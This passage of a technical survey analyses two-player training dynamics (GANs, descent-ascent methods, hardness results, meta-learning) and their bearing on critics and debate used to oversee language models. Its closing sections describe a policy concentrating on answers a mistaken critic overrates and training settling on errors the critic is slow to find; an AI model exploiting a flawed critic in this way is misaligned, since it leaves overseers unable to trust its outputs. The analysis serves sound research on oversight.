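### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same rotation in a GAN with two parameters. The real data are always the number 0, the generator always produces the number $\theta$, and the discriminator scores a number $u$ as $\psi u$. The training objective is

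$$L(\theta,\psi) = \ell(\psi\theta) + \ell(0), \qquad \ell(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

The slope of $\ell$ at zero is 1/2, so near the equilibrium $L$ is approximately $\theta\psi/2$ plus a constant, and the eigenvalues of the gradient field's Jacobian are $\pm i/2$. Simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate. In the experiments, alternating updates circled it and two-timescale updates did not help.

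Suppose the generator has reached the right answer, $\theta = 0$. The objective no longer depends on $\psi$, so nothing moves the discriminator's slope to zero, and any remaining slope pushes the generator off again. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs have a similar problem, because natural images may occupy a thin surface in the space of all pixel values, and nothing in the objective pushes the discriminator to flatten its slope across that surface. Earlier work had proved local convergence for data whose distribution has a density.

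The cure they recommend is a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. In the Dirac-GAN it equals $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and it changes the eigenvalues to

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}.$$

Any positive penalty weight $\gamma$ makes the real parts of the eigenvalues negative, and at $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears. Adding noise to the data has a similar effect. The penalty also provides the strong concavity that the tracking bounds require. It doesn't move the equilibrium, because the ideal discriminator is zero there, but it would pull a critic away from a nonzero best response.

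### Averages and last iterates

The average over a cycling run can converge even though the run does not. In the alternating game each round changes $x$ by $-\eta y_{t+1}$. Adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{\eta T}.$$

If the run starts at $(1,0)$, $x$ stays between about $-1$ and 1, so at $\eta = 0.1$ the average of $y$ is at most about $20/T$. The same argument bounds the average of $x$ by about $10/T$. After 1,000 rounds both averages are within 0.02 of the solution, but the last iterate is still about 1 away from it.

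*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves a $1/T$ rate for matrix games, in which each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions. The rate applies to the duality gap, the total that the players could gain if each switched to the best response to the other's strategy. If some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, the gap of the averaged strategies after $T$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/T$ for a small enough constant step size. For other matrix games, the paper proves the rate only close to an equilibrium, though its numerical bounds for up to 50 rounds suggest that the rate holds more widely. The known rate for simultaneous updates is $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes a thousand rounds with alternating updates and a million with simultaneous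 ones.

In a matrix game, the average of two strategies is another strategy, and its payoff against a fixed opponent is the average of their payoffs. This need not hold when averaging network weights. A network that computes $w_2\tanh(w_1 u)$ gives the same outputs with weights $(1,1)$ as with $(-1,-1)$, but averaging those weights gives $(0,0)$, and the network then outputs zero for every input. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, call averaged iterates "nonsensical models" in applications such as GANs.

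Deploying a checkpoint chosen at random from the run would reproduce the average payoff against an attacker who can't tell which checkpoint it faces. An attacker who can tell does better. If it can choose any $y$ between $-1$ and 1, it gains $|x|$, which averages 0.64 around a circle of radius 1 and is 0 at the solution.

### Update rules that damp the rotation

Several methods make the last iterate converge on $xy$. Write $z$ for the pair $(x,y)$ and $V(z) = (-\nabla_x f, \nabla_y f)$ for the direction in which the players move. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original position:

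$$\tilde z_t = z_t + \eta V(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta V(\tilde z_t).$$

Because the trial point lies further round the circle, its gradient points slightly inward. The distance shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$ per step, but each step needs two gradient evaluations. Optimistic updates avoid the second evaluation by extrapolating from the previous gradient:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + 2\eta V(z_t) - \eta V(z_{t-1}).$$

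Momentum normally adds a fraction of the last move to the next one. Negative momentum subtracts it, so the outer update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\nabla_x f + m(x_t - x_{t-1}), \qquad m < 0,$$

and the inner update has the same extra term. On bilinear games this converges only with alternating updates, a 2019 result by Gidel and colleagues that Feng and colleagues recover in their continuous-time model. They also find a trade-off near an equilibrium when the players interact strongly. Negative momentum allows larger steps, but positive momentum converges faster when the steps are small. Lorraine damps the rotation with a complex-valued momentum term while the parameters themselves stay real.

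Shugart and Altschuler keep plain simultaneous updates and make some of the step sizes negative. The outer player uses $h$ and the inner player $-h$ in one step, and they swap signs in the next, so each player moves in the wrong direction for its own objective half the time. The two steps together multiply both coordinates by $1-h^2$ on $xy$.

| Method on $xy$, step size 0.1 | Gradients per player per step | Long-run change in distance per 100 steps |
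|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | × 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | × 1 |
| Extragradient | 2 | × 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | × 0.60 |
| Alternating, momentum −0.5 | 1 | × 0.86 |
| Negative step sizes | 1 | × 0.61 |

The guarantees are narrower than they may appear in the table. Noisy gradients can stop the extragradient and optimistic methods from converging even on bilinear games, unless the trainer reduces the noise or adjusts the step sizes. The proofs for negative step sizes cover payoffs that are convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. The schedule above can fail when the gradients are nonlinear, so a randomized schedule replaces it. In the general convex-concave case, the guarantee applies to the best iterate instead of the last.

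### Cycles that trap the remedies

A tiny change to the bilinear game defeats most of these methods. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study

$$f(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right).$$

At $\varepsilon = 4$ this payoff is the double-peaked payoff of the previous section plus a constant. For small $\varepsilon$ it has an attracting cycle close to the circle of radius $\sqrt{4/3}$, or about 1.15, and the two gradients are never both zero on the cycle. Near the origin, the new term pushes the players outward by about $\varepsilon\eta/2$ of their distance from the origin per step, while extragradient pulls them inward by about $\eta^2/2$ of it, so the net movement is outward when the step size $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon$.

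At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss on the cycle never goes much above 0.67. But when $x$ is furthest from zero, a best-responding opponent could raise the loss to about 4.3. At the solution, $x = 0$, the worst-case loss is 0.0025.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that a run converges to an attractor with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if it starts close enough and its shrinking steps are small enough. The theorem covers simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates, with any fixed number of inner steps per outer step. In another of their examples, a stable solution exists, but an unstable cycle around it repels approaching runs. Adam failed on both examples, and the average over a whole run converged to a point that was not even stationary. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large networks.

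### What the impossibility and hardness results rule out

Hsieh and colleagues' theorem concerns particular algorithms. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, asks whether any algorithm could converge in every well-behaved game. He calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where all the players' gradients vanish and almost never converges to a strict maximum, a point from which every player could lower its loss by moving in any direction. He constructs a smooth two-player game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum, so a reasonable algorithm must cycle or diverge. Divergence is not an acceptable outcome either, because the losses go to infinity far from the origin.

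This rules out a universal guarantee, even with unlimited time. The players' interaction is zero-sum, but each player also has its own loss term, so the full game is not zero-sum. For a fully zero-sum game, Letcher proves cycling only for certain existing methods, including extragradient, with small enough learning rates. Adding a good solution does not restore the guarantee, because he can make the region that leads to it arbitrarily small. These results do not show that a particular GAN or debate system will cycle.

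*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) considers points where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ spans the whole domain, such a point may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. If $\delta$ is small enough, one always exists, but finding it is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player matrix game that isn't zero-sum is among the hardest problems in the class.

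Another bound needs no unproved assumption about complexity classes. An algorithm that can only query the payoff's values and gradients can need a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when the accuracy and smoothness requirements are modest. The corresponding number for minimizing a single loss is of order $1/\varepsilon$.

These proofs rely on joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may do. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) finds that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard when the two players have different constraints, even if the payoff is bilinear. Most training games have independent constraints, and the 2020 result left that case open.

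A series of papers settled whether min-max optimization is hard when each player chooses freely from a box. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that it is PPAD-hard. The paper also noted that descent-ascent, unlike gradient descent, has no potential function, a quantity that falls until the process stops. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) added an exponential lower bound on the number of queries. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem is hard even for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

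As far as anyone knows, these results rule out a fast method that works for every smooth payoff. They concern worst cases, so a particular training run may still converge quickly. Payoffs that are concave in $y$ remain tractable when the constraints are independent. However, the theorems concern finding points where neither player can improve by a small move, which is a weaker condition than an oversight claim requires.

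### Networks and local solutions with provable convergence

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives conditions under which alternating updates do reach an equilibrium between two neural networks. The payoff must be well behaved as a function of the networks' outputs, but it can have any number of local maxima and minima as a function of their weights. Each player has a strongly convex penalty on its own outputs, and the interaction between the players is bilinear. If the networks have two layers, are wide enough, and start from random Gaussian weights, then with high probability the number of steps needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

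The required width grows as $n^3/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. A thousand examples with a hundred features each would require ten million hidden units, ignoring constants. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention debate between language models as a motivation, but a judge's votes are not a bilinear function of what the debaters write.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, aim for local minimax points, where a local best response protects the outer player against small changes. Some earlier methods could stop at a point where the inner player was not even at a local maximum. Their method adds a variable $v$ that slowly follows $y$ and holds it back:

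$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \tfrac{\eta}{\tau}\nabla_x f, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\big(\nabla_y f - s(y_t - v_t)\big), \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \tfrac{\eta s}{\tau}(y_t - v_t).$$

Here $s$ sets the strength of the pull and $\tau$ slows $x$ and $v$ down. After each update the algorithm tries a random nearby $y$ and keeps it if the payoff rises by more than a set margin. If progress stalls, it restarts with different settings and eventually from new points.

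Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that the whole run almost surely converges to a "calm" local minimax point, where, after the outer player moves, the inner player can restore its payoff by moving at most a fixed multiple of that distance. The proof assumes that such a point exists, which excludes the double-peaked game, and that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at every stationary point. For a critic with a billion parameters, a small random change would probably almost never produce a better attack.

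### Past opponents and populations

Another remedy is to keep earlier opponents and train against them as well as the current one, so that the outer player cannot forget attacks it has learned to resist. Whether this helps depends on how training combines the old opponents. Suppose each player in the game $xy$ takes simultaneous steps of size 0.1 against the plain average of all the other's positions so far. The average lags behind the current position, which makes the overshoot worse, and the distance from equilibrium grows about 14-fold in 100 steps, compared with 1.64-fold against the current position alone.

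Fictitious play also uses the opponent's history, but each player computes a full best response to it. In finite zero-sum games, the players' average strategies then converge to equilibrium, although their latest strategies may not. Nan and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that the alternating version can converge as slowly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

In both small examples, training against the worst stored opponent works better than averaging over all of them. With $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ stored, the outer player's loss on $xy$ is $\max(x, -x) = |x|$, and small steps lead to $x = 0$. The same two opponents give the same loss in the double-peaked game, where a single warm-started opponent kept returning to an outdated peak. However, the outer player has to evaluate every stored opponent at each step, which takes a lot of compute when each one is a large network.

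Even a large population contains only attacks that some opponent has found.

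## What GAN training showed about weak and strong discriminators

GANs are the best-documented case of alternating updates between neural networks. The results below are useful because researchers could freeze a generator, keep training the discriminator, and see how far the discriminator had been from its best response. They are otherwise mostly of historical interest, because diffusion models have replaced GANs in most image generation.

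### The objective and the convergence proof

A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ gives each image $u$ a probability of being real. The original version has a single payoff, which the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes:

$$V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(u)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

In each of the $k$ discriminator steps of a round, the trainer draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, then moves the discriminator's weights up the gradient of $V$. In the generator step, the trainer draws fresh noise and moves the generator's weights down the gradient, which passes back through the discriminator to the generated pixels and then to the generator.

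If $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images, the best response to a fixed generator is

$$D^*(u) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(u)}{p_{\text{data}}(u) + p_g(u)}.$$

Substituting it into $V$ gives the generator's true score:

$$\varphi(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two distributions are equal and $\log 2$ when they do not overlap. The true score therefore runs from $-1.39$ for a perfect copy of the data to 0 when the discriminator is always right.

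Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution $p_g$ converges to the data distribution if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update of $p_g$ improves the payoff $V$ against that optimum. For a fixed discriminator, $V$ is linear in $p_g$. The payoff against the optimal discriminator is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in $p_g$, and small downhill steps reach its only minimum. The proof updates $p_g$ directly, but training updates the generator's weights, and the payoff need not be convex in those. With $k = 1$, the algorithm also updates the discriminator only once per generator step, whereas the proof assumes it reaches its optimum each time.

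### Mode collapse under a lagging discriminator

Suppose that half the real images are a certain cat and half are a certain dog, and that the generator produces the cat with probability $q$. The slope of $V$ in $q$ is

$$\log\frac{1 - D(\text{cat})}{1 - D(\text{dog})}.$$

At $q = 0.6$, an optimal discriminator makes this slope 0.20, so the generator reduces $q$ toward the correct value of one half. A discriminator still fitted to $q = 0.4$ makes the slope $-0.20$, so the generator produces even more cats. If the discriminator stays frozen, the slope never changes and $q$ rises to 1. The training loss is then $-1.50$, but the true score is $-0.95$. A training loss below $-1.39$ is a sign of lag, because a discriminator that answered "50%" to everything would score higher.

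In mode collapse, the generator produces only some of the kinds of image in the data, such as cats. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". Once the discriminator learns to rate cat images as less likely to be real, the generator can switch to dogs.

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, produced this behaviour on a small dataset and found a way to stop it. The data were points in the plane, in eight tight clusters on a circle of radius 2. With standard alternating updates, the generator put most of its probability on one cluster, then moved to another, and never settled. Their method simulates $K$ further discriminator updates before each generator step, computes the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator, and differentiates through the simulated updates. It then discards the simulated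 updates and gives the real discriminator one ordinary step. With $K = 10$, the generator spread over all eight clusters and converged.

Unrolling gives the generator a better discriminator to train against and restores part of the response term. Metz and colleagues separated these effects by blocking the gradient through the simulated updates, which removes the response term. In ordinary training, three unrolling steps were enough with or without the response term. When the generator took five steps for each discriminator step, five unrolling steps were enough with the response term and ten without it. This fits the envelope theorem, since the discriminator was further from its optimum in the second setup.

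Metz and colleagues also tried keeping old discriminators. An ensemble of the most recent ones did not visibly improve stability. Ensembles of five with longer gaps between members made training less stable, and the researchers suspect that the generator exploited regions where the older members had never trained.

In a harder test, each image contained three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. The table gives the average number of combinations that appeared in 25,600 samples.

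| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than ten unrolling steps did, and reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Mode collapse can come from the discriminator's limited capacity or from its lag behind the optimum, and we can't determine which by counting missing combinations. A single unrolling step was sometimes worse than none, perhaps because it made the generator and discriminator oscillate. Unrolling also adds compute to each generator step in proportion to the number of unrolling steps, $K$.

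On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, samples from all settings looked about equally good, so people could not tell from them that images were missing. Metz and colleagues then searched each generator for its closest match to given training images. Generators trained with ten unrolling steps had the closest match for 61% of the images, while those trained without unrolling had it for 0.63%.

### A discriminator that is too good

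Training the discriminator for longer reduces lag, but it can also destroy the generator's gradient. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) showed why. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into 12,288 pixel values can only produce images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions within the space of all images. Natural images probably lie near another low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces almost never align perfectly, so some discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, and its gradient is zero at almost every point of both surfaces, which gives the generator nothing to learn from.

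If a discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of this perfect one, in both its values and its slopes, the generator's gradient is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's weights affect its images. The better the discriminator, the smaller the gradient.

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze each generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator that produced very good samples. The norm of the generator's gradient fell by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

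Most GANs use the alternative loss $-\log D(G(z))$, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended. If $s$ is the discriminator's raw score, with $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the slope in $s$ is $-D$ for the original loss and $-(1-D)$ for the alternative. When $D = 0.001$ for a generated image, these slopes have sizes 0.001 and 0.999. But the larger slope also multiplies any noise in the discriminator's own slope. In the frozen-generator experiment, the gradients of the alternative loss became large and noisy unless the GAN had already converged, and using them made the images worse.

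The alternative loss can also favour mode collapse when the discriminator is optimal. If both distributions have densities, its gradient equals that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\|p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the cat and dog example, a generator that never produces the dog has a KL divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which maximum likelihood minimises, would be infinite. The JSD term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the generator away from the data.

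Lag and saturation are therefore separate failures. In the notation of the earlier sections, the outer gradient is

$$\nabla_x f(x,y) = \nabla\varphi(x) + \big[\nabla_x f(x,y) - \nabla\varphi(x)\big].$$

Lag enters through the term in brackets. When the payoff saturates, $\varphi$ is flat and $\nabla\varphi$ is zero, so the outer player has no gradient to follow even if the inner player tracks its optimum perfectly. Taking more inner steps corrects lag but makes saturation worse. If a developer freezes the outer player and trains the inner one further, the inner payoff rises under both lag and saturation, so the developer also has to check whether the outer gradient settles on a useful direction or shrinks toward zero.

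### Critics meant to reach their optimum

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the objective with one that still gives the generator a useful gradient when the discriminator is optimal. Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line in the plane and the generated data on a parallel line at distance $|\theta|$. The JSD is $\log 2$ for every nonzero $\theta$ and drops to 0 only at $\theta = 0$, so a generator at distance 0.01 gets the same score as one at distance 10. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals $|\theta|$, so reducing it by gradient descent moves $\theta$ toward 0 from any starting value.

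It is also the solution of an inner maximization:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\|h\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_{\text{data}}}[h(u)] - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_g}[h(u)].$$

The function $h$ is the critic, which can output any real number instead of a probability. The constraint limits the difference between its outputs for any two inputs to at most the distance between those inputs. The critic therefore cannot change abruptly between real and generated images and stay flat on both sides. By the envelope theorem, the slope of the best critic gives the gradient of the Wasserstein distance, so Arjovsky and colleagues argue that trainers can and should train the critic to optimality. They add that this makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from optimizing the generator against a fixed discriminator.

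*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) used five critic steps per generator step and enforced the critic's Lipschitz constraint by clipping every weight to between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, which the paper called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) followed that implementation closely and trained the critic for 100 steps in each of the first 25 rounds and again after every 500 generator steps. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that pushes the norm of the critic's gradient toward 1 (WGAN-GP). The critic still may not reach its optimum, and *Summable Reparameterizations of Wasserstein Critics in the One-Dimensional Setting* (2017) notes that a critic short of its optimum can make the generator diverge or collapse.

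Even an optimal critic's scores can be misleading. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) gives a case where the scores are highest away from the real data. For a simpler example, suppose the real data are at 1 and 5 and the generated data are at 0 and 4, all equally likely. The Wasserstein distance is 1, and $h(u) = u$ is an optimal critic. Following its slope correctly moves both generated points right by the same amount, but it scores the generated point at 4 higher than the real point at 1.

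### Separate learning rates

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. They used the two-timescale theory described earlier to prove that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the discriminator converges for each fixed generator and that its solution moves smoothly as the generator changes. It also requires smooth gradients, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation.

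They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images inside an image classifier. Lower is better.

| Network and dataset | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | FID, separate rates | FID, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
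| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

In the DCGAN rows, the generator has the larger learning rate (50 times larger for faces), although the theory requires the generator to be the slower player. Heusel and colleagues explain that how much the generator disturbs the discriminator also depends on the generator's loss, its architecture and the strength of the signal reaching it. That is reasonable, but it means that the ratio of the learning rates does not show which player is faster. The results show that tuning the two rates separately gives better images, but FID does not measure whether the discriminator stayed closer to its best response. The table also uses the best point in each run, and some runs got worse afterwards.

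Absolute step sizes also matter. In *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, Rosca (2023) attributes some instabilities in two-player training to the gap between finite steps and the smooth motion they approximate. The outward spiral in the game $xy$ is a simple example.

### The case for an imperfect discriminator

*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar, 2019) argues that GANs work because the discriminator is not optimal. An unconstrained discriminator can always become perfect by exploiting flaws that no person would see, so its optimal payoff cannot rank generators. If the discriminator is constrained, its optimum depends on a measure of distance between images, and the usual choice, pixel-by-pixel distance, is a poor guide to what looks similar. The paper cites a case where training a generator with an optimal-transport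 solver approximated the Wasserstein distance better than WGAN-GP did but produced worse images.

If $\varphi$ is flat, any useful gradient must come from the discriminator's distance from its optimum. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the speed of learning supplies the information. A discriminator picks up obvious flaws quickly and subtle ones slowly, so joint training settles near generators whose remaining flaws are slow to learn. They call this implicit competitive regularization, and illustrate it with

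$$f(x,y) = x^2 + 10xy + y^2.$$

The inner player can make this payoff arbitrarily large for every $x$, so the true worst case is always infinite. Yet simultaneous updates with an outer step size of 0.09 and an inner step size of 0.01 converge to $(0,0)$, where $y = 0$ is the inner player's worst possible reply to $x = 0$. If the step sizes are equal or swapped, the players diverge. A run can therefore settle at a point where both gradients are zero because the inner player updates too slowly to move away from a bad reply.

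Two experiments support the argument. Schäfer and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits until the images were good, then froze the generator and trained only the discriminator. The discriminator's loss, which had stayed fairly stable during joint training, quickly fell almost to zero. They also trained discriminators on CIFAR-10 against frozen generators of different quality. All the discriminators eventually became almost perfect, but they improved more slowly against the better generators.

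They also used competitive gradient descent, in which each player's update accounts for the other's simultaneous step. Combined with the Wasserstein loss and no explicit constraint on the critic, it gave the highest image-quality scores of any combination they tested, but needed more computation than one strong alternative.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks. On the game $xy$, one step of competitive gradient descent divides the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the method may help simply by damping rotation. Schäfer and colleagues did not fully test their assumption that quickly learned flaws are the visible ones, and they describe the resulting stability as often weak and temporary. Metz and colleagues' results are also partly evidence against the claim, since their generators covered more of the data against a better discriminator. The two sets of results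 are compatible if a discriminator ten steps ahead is still far from perfect.

### What carries over to language-model critics

A language model's answer is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a critic's score has no gradient with respect to the text. Trainers usually use reinforcement learning instead, sampling answers, scoring them, and raising the probability of those that score well. The theorem about vanishing gradients does not apply directly because it concerns gradients in pixel space. The claim about thin surfaces does not apply either, because a language model normally gives every token sequence a nonzero probability. Adding noise to the input and penalizing the critic's gradient have no direct equivalent for text. Wasserstein critics are also a poor analogy, because reinforcement learning uses only the critic's scores, and a Wasserstein critic can have the right gradients while scoring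 a fake above a real example.

Heusel and colleagues trained a text GAN whose generator produced 32 characters at a time. Separate learning rates slightly reduced the divergence between the statistics of generated and real text, from 0.38 to 0.35. The samples include garbled text such as "Dry Hall Sitning tven the concer", so the experiment provides little evidence about critics that read arguments.

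Saturation does carry over from GANs, and it appears in the scores. Suppose a critic learns to persuade the judge to reject every answer, right or wrong. In the debate system of Kenton and colleagues, all of Alice's answers would then get zero votes out of eight. Because the rewards would be equal, the answerer would have nothing to learn from, however well the critic tracked its best response. Fixing this would require a better judge or limits on what the critic may argue, not more critic training. Some training recipes divide rewards by their spread within a group of answers. If the remaining spread is mostly judge noise, this amplifies the noise, much as the alternative GAN loss does.

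The argument behind mode collapse also applies to discrete outputs. When the critic is fixed, the expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities, so without a further penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the answers the critic scores highest. For a mathematics problem, this is harmless if those answers are correct, but if the critic mistakenly scores flawed answers highest, the model will concentrate on them.

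The case for an imperfect discriminator is the hardest to transfer to alignment. Flaws that no viewer would notice don't matter in a generated image, so a discriminator that is slow to find them does no harm. But an error in a long proof or a program can be hard to find and serious. If training settles because the critic learns slowly, the errors left in the answers will be the ones that take longest to find.

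## Short inner loops and multiple solutions in meta-learning

When the two players' objectives are not exactly opposed, the outer player generally needs the response term. Much of the evidence about approximating this term comes from meta-learning, in which one training process tunes another. The outer parameters may be a network's initial weights, its learning rate or its architecture, and the inner parameters are the weights that training produces.

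### How much of the response a short inner loop recovers

A variant of the bilevel example in the first section has inner loss $g = \tfrac12(y-x)^2$ and outer loss $f = \tfrac12(y-1)^2$. The best response is $y = x$, the outer optimum is $x = 1$, and the response term is again the whole outer gradient.

Unrolling, which Metz and colleagues used for GANs, restores the term by differentiating through the inner player's steps. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$ from a starting point $y_0$,

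$$y_K = x + (1-\eta)^K(y_0 - x), \qquad \frac{dy_K}{dx} = 1 - (1-\eta)^K.$$

The true response is 1. Five steps of size 0.1 recover 41% of it, and recovering 99% takes 44 steps.

How much this matters depends on where the inner player starts. If it starts each round at its optimum, $y_0 = x$, the outer gradient is $0.41(x-1)$. This has the right sign, so the outer player still reaches $x = 1$, only more slowly. If the inner player restarts from $y_0 = 0$ every round, five steps take it to $0.41x$, and the outer player gets a loss of zero by moving to $x = 2.44$. Training the inner player to convergence then gives $y = 2.44$ and an outer loss of 1.04, worse than the 0.5 at $x = 0$. This error, called truncation bias, occurs because the outer player has optimized for an inner player that always stops after five steps.

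Truncation can also reverse the gradient. Suppose the inner player has two parameters, one with much less curvature than the other:

$$g = \tfrac12(y_1 - x)^2 + \tfrac{0.01}{2}(y_2 + x)^2.$$

The best response is $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = -x$. If the outer loss is $y_1 + 2y_2$, its true slope in $x$ is $-1$. Five inner steps recover 41% of the response in $y_1$ but only 0.5% in $y_2$, so the estimated slope is $+0.40$. The sign stays wrong until the inner loop runs for almost 700 steps.

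*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect for quadratic inner losses in general. Unrolling $K$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\eta K)$ to the curvature in every direction before inverting the curvature matrix. Directions with curvature much smaller than $1/(\eta K)$ barely contribute to the outer gradient.

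### Implicit differentiation and penalty methods

Unrolling must store every inner step because the derivative passes back through all of them, whereas implicit differentiation needs only the final point. It uses the formula for $dy^*/dx$ from the first section, but avoids inverting the curvature matrix $H = \nabla^2_{yy} g$ by solving $Hv = \nabla_y f$ for the vector $v$. The conjugate gradient method does this using only products of $H$ with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

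Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, used this method to learn initial weights $x$. Their inner player minimizes the training loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|y-x\|^2$, which keeps the trained weights close to the initial ones. The response is then

$$\frac{dy^*}{dx} = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla^2 \ell_{\text{train}}(y^*)\right)^{-1}.$$

If the inner problem is strongly convex, the method can provably compute the outer gradient to any accuracy with at most twice the memory of a single gradient, however many inner steps it takes. In the paper's test on an image dataset, unrolling filled the memory of a 12-gigabyte graphics card after about 16 inner steps. On a synthetic regression problem, two conjugate gradient steps left a small error in the outer gradient, and five removed it. However, the formula assumes that the inner player has reached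 an optimum and that the matrix has an inverse.

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives altogether. They turn the nested problem into a single minimization:

$$\min_{x,y}\; f(x,y) + \lambda\left[g(x,y) - \min_z g(x,z)\right].$$

The bracket measures how far $y$ falls short of the inner optimum, and a large $\lambda$ makes falling short expensive. For a fixed $x$, let $y_\lambda$ minimize the whole expression and let $z^*$ minimize $g$ alone. The outer gradient is then

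$$\nabla_x f(x,y_\lambda) + \lambda\left[\nabla_x g(x,y_\lambda) - \nabla_x g(x,z^*)\right].$$

The difference in brackets, multiplied by $\lambda$, approximates the response term. In the one-parameter example, the approximate gradient is $\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}(x-1)$, which is 91% of the true gradient when $\lambda = 10$.

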